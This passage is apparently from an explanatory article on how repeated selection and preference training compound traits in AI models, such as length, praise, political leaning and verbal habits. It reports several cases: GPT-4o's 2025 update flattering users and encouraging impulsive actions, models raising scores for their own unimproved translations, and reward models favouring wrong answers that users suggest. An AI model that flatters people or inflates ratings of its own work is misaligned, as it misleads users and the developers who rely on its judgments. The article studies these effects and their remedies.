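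*Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) reaches a more optimistic conclusion from the same formula, describing repeated preference training as a steady approach to a target distribution in which each reply's probability is proportional to exp(*r*). With β = 1 and only two possible replies, one with praise and one without, the target for praise would be 62%. But the share of praise passes 62% in the sixth round and keeps rising, so repeated training overshoots the target unless someone stops it.

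Mistakes in the judging can persist in the same way. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) points out that if noisy preferences distort one round's model, starting the next round from that model carries the distortion forward.

### Training only on the winners

The effects of selection can compound even without a preference-training method. Users of the image generator Midjourney typically see four pictures and enlarge their favourite, and a public dataset called JourneyDB collects the enlarged ones. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when the next model trains on such choices in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. In their theory, a person picks one of *K* outputs, each with probability proportional to exp(*r*), where *r* is the output's reward. The next model never receives the rewards or the rejected outputs.

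When *K* is very large, the same formula applies with β = 1. Ten rounds of such selection have the same effect as a single preference update with a tenth of the penalty. Growth is slower when *K* is smaller. If the clinic's users always choose between two replies and praise has an advantage of 0.5, the share of praise rises from 10% to 26% after five rounds and 53% after ten.

Restarting from the original weights doesn't help in this idealised loop, because the model learns its training data perfectly and the selected replies already contain the gains from earlier rounds. Mixing in original text does help. With a very large *K*, the share of praise levels off at about 19% if half of the training data is original, but at about 78% if only a tenth is. Ferbach and colleagues proved a general limit on how far the model can move, provided that there is enough original data. If people choose between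 two outputs, there must be more original examples than selected ones, and if they choose among four, there must be more than three times as many original examples as selected ones.

Selecting outputs for one quality can also amplify another unintentionally. In an experiment with small photographs in ten classes, such as aeroplanes and dogs, Ferbach and colleagues had a model generate 50,000 images per round and kept 2,500 for training. The selection favoured images that a classifier could identify with high confidence, whatever the class. The classes became increasingly unequal in size because the classifier was more confident about some than others. When two thirds of the training images were real, the classes stayed roughly equal and the average confidence still rose.

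### Answers that keep getting longer

Ren and colleagues tested selection in language models by training Llama 2 7B on its own answers. In each round, the model wrote several answers to a prompt, another language model ranked them by helpfulness, and DPO trained the model on the best and worst answers as a pair. Its answers became much longer than those of a model trained only with supervised fine-tuning, and longer than those of a model trained with an older preference method.

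The researchers then added "you are a laconic agent and prefer concise answers" to the judge's instructions. The answers lengthened more slowly and remained about as helpful. A stronger demand for short answers significantly reduced helpfulness. Since only the judge's instructions had changed, the judge's preferences must have caused much of the growth in length. The comparison with the older method is less informative because the two methods also used different feedback.

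GPT-4's helpfulness ratings rose as the answers got longer. Language models often rate longer answers higher, so some of the apparent improvement may reflect a bias that GPT-4 shares with the judge that selected the outputs. Having people compare answers of similar length would give a better measure.

The share of replies with praise can't exceed 100%, but average length has no such limit. Suppose answer lengths follow a bell curve with an average of 100 words and a standard deviation of 20, and each extra word adds 0.01 to *r*/β. Under the formula, each round adds four words to the average and leaves the spread unchanged. The average reaches 140 words after ten rounds and keeps growing. In practice, growth would stop when the judge no longer preferred longer answers or the model couldn't write them.

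### When a model grades its own revisions

Selection can also inflate a model's opinion of its own work without changing the model's weights. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested this with self-refinement, in which six models criticised and revised their own answers for ten rounds on translation, writing and mathematics tasks. A program kept a revision only if the model rated it higher than the previous version.

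For translation, the models deducted one point for each minor error and five for each major one, up to a total of 25. A graduate student used the same scheme to check 50 Yoruba-to-English translations from three of the models, before and after the ten rounds. The table shows how many points higher the model's rating was than the student's.

| Model | First version | After ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
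| GPT-4 | 8.1 | 14.6 |
| Gemini | 9.6 | 17.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 19.6 | 21.9 |

The human ratings did not measurably improve in any of the three. In one example, the original sentence was about mice that no longer had diabetes, but GPT-4 wrote that four rats had developed it. After two revisions, the error was still there and the human rating was still −11, but GPT-4's rating had risen from −11 to a perfect 0.

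Xu and colleagues interpret the gap as a preference for the model's own writing. Some of the increase could come from chance, because keeping only higher-rated versions favours those whose ratings are too high by luck. If all 11 versions were equally good and each rating had an independent random error of about four points, the highest rating would be about six points too high on average. Researchers could test this by having the model rate the final version again in a fresh conversation, which would remove the effect of luck but not a real preference. Chance can't explain why the models overrated their first versions, but leniency towards all translations could.

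Self-refinement improved results in the writing task, where each text had to include about 30 given concepts. GPT-3.5 included all of them in about 2% of its first texts and about 20% by the fifth round, although its own estimate rose faster. Self-refinement may have helped here because a missing word is easier to recognise than a mistranslation. Accurate external feedback reduced the overrating, and larger models were also less prone to it. All six models date from 2024 or earlier.

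### Goblins and flattery

Developers have reported rewarded habits in widely used models. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. The use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after GPT-5.1 launched. The habit became more noticeable with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI traced much of it to "Nerdy", a personality that users could select. Nerdy produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so a Nerdy response contained, on average, about 78 times as many mentions as other responses.

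A reward meant to encourage a playful style caused the model's habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined, this reward tended to be higher for answers that mentioned either creature than for other answers to the same task. During training, such mentions increased by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy instructions as with them. OpenAI describes a loop in which rewarded answers contain the habit, the model produces it more often, and some of those answers become fine-tuning data. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples with goblins and gremlins.

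This is unusually direct evidence that a reward for one style can spread a verbal habit to other styles. It is weaker evidence for the loop through fine-tuning data, because the habit had already spread beyond the Nerdy instructions during reward training, and the reward alone may explain the spread. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy option but mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did, which fits the loop. However, its training began before OpenAI had found the cause. To measure the loop's contribution, OpenAI would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with the creature examples in its fine-tuning data and one without.

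OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words from the training data. The search also found "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon", which a filter for "goblin" alone would have missed. Most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

An earlier case involved flattery. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, which it began withdrawing three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. It had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI acknowledged in a passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* that the changes weakened the influence of the main reward. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term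 feedback.

The flattery appeared in a single update, so it doesn't show growth from one model to the next. But reward training involves many small steps, each starting from the latest weights, and a preference can compound within one training run. Flattery could also pass to later models, because developers reuse model-written answers. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) quotes a description of OpenAI's process that includes fine-tuning on ideal responses "written by humans or existing models".

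### When poorly served users leave

Users also select data when they decide whether to keep using a model. If the clinic's chatbot works better for managers than for receptionists, the receptionists may stop using it, and the next version would then be trained mostly on managers' conversations. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) simulated this kind of feedback in *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop*. "Performative" means that a model's behaviour changes the data that people later supply.

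In the main experiment, models continued news articles. The researchers treated left-leaning articles as the poorly served group and reduced their share of the prompts from 40% to 22% over three rounds. (One passage in the paper reverses the starting counts.) They then tested each model on an equal mix of left- and right-leaning articles. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B's continuations leaned right.

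| Each round started from | Training text | Before the loop | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest model | Human | 56% | 60% |
| Latest model | Generated | 56% | 71% |
| Original model | Human | 56% | 61% |
| Original model | Generated | 56% | 65% |

Generated text therefore added about 11 percentage points when training continued from the latest model, but only about 4 when training restarted. This agrees with the other evidence that carrying weights forward makes bias more likely to grow.

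The falling share of left-leaning prompts explains little of the growth. In a test with Llama 2 7B, the right-leaning share rose from 58% to 74% when the left-leaning group shrank, to 75% when the group stayed the same size, and to 71% when the researchers also reused the same prompts in every round. The experiment is good evidence that training on generated text can strengthen a political leaning, but it doesn't show that departing users make the problem worse. The researchers also set the departure rate in advance, so no real users reacted to the models.

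In a separate test with mathematics problems, the gap between accuracy on easy and hard problems narrowed, but overall accuracy also fell, so the narrower gap wasn't an improvement in fairness.

Wang and colleagues tested several remedies. Keeping all earlier data slowed the growth of the political leaning, whereas in the earlier experiment with GPT-2 it had brought the leaning below its starting level. Their own method worked best on the news task. It generated at least four continuations for each prompt, with extra attempts for the poorly served group, and favoured those that were fluent and similar to the human article's continuation. In a second task, on creative and factual writing, keeping all earlier data worked slightly better than their method.

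The news remedy requires the human continuation for comparison. A company that collects new questions from users has no such text, so it would need to learn what a good answer looks like from another source.

### When selection restrains a bias

In the compounding formula, a trait grows only if replies that have it receive higher rewards. If the trait doesn't affect rewards, its share stays the same, and if it lowers them, its share falls. Wang and colleagues' DPO experiments fit this. When they chose pairs only for coherence, the right-leaning share went from 63% to 61% when training continued from the latest model. Coherence had little connection with politics, so repeatedly selecting for it improved the writing without strengthening the leaning. The study covers only three rounds, so a weak connection might not have shown up.

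A useful judge needs information that the model being judged doesn't already have. In Ren and colleagues' earlier rule-guessing task, a program that checked rules against the original examples corrected more errors than the models did. A quality filter also helped preserve sentence structure in chains of retrained models. But information about one property doesn't help a judge protect another, and the rule checker left the planted bias in place. At the clinic, a judge would need the staff survey as well as the waiting times to catch an overly cheerful summary.

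The judge's preferences also need to differ from the model's. Language models don't always favour their own writing. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tested 20 models and found that eight favoured their own text, nine rated it lower and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat had the strongest preference for its own text, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest preference against it. Training can also change this preference. In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025), fine-tuning Llama models on human-written data reduced it more than fine-tuning on generated data.

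Using a different model as judge isn't enough, because it may have the same bias. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models, which are trained to score answers for preference training, to see whether they would score a wrong answer higher when a user suggested it. On school mathematics questions where a reward model otherwise scored the right answer higher, the user's suggestion led it to score the wrong one higher in 25% to 87% of cases, depending on the model. Training with any of these reward models could make a chatbot more flattering, even if it had no such tendency at the start.

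Human judges have their own tastes, and their choices can be careless or manipulated. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* raises this as a limitation of Ferbach and colleagues' theory. Random errors mostly weaken the average preference and slow the growth, while errors that consistently favour one kind of answer give it an advantage that compounds.

Even careful selection for one model can backfire when several models train on each other's text. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, extended the theory to two models whose users have different preferences. With a single model, more human selection always brings the outputs closer to what its users want. With two, stronger selection for one also changes the text that the other learns from. The first model then trains on the second's output, which can cancel or even reverse the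 benefit. The theory assumes that every round includes enough real data for both models to stabilize.

Developers can look for an unwanted advantage before training by comparing the selected outputs with all the candidates. If 10% of the clinic chatbot's candidate replies contain praise but 15% of the winners do, the advantage is about 0.5, enough to raise the share of replies with praise to 94% in ten rounds. OpenAI made this kind of check when it compared answers with and without creature words, but the habit had already reached users. Checking before training also avoids the work of reversing a habit later. In the idealised example, a judge who disliked praise as much as the first judge had liked it would need ten more rounds to bring the share from 94% back to 10%. Restoring a saved copy of the original model would do it at once.
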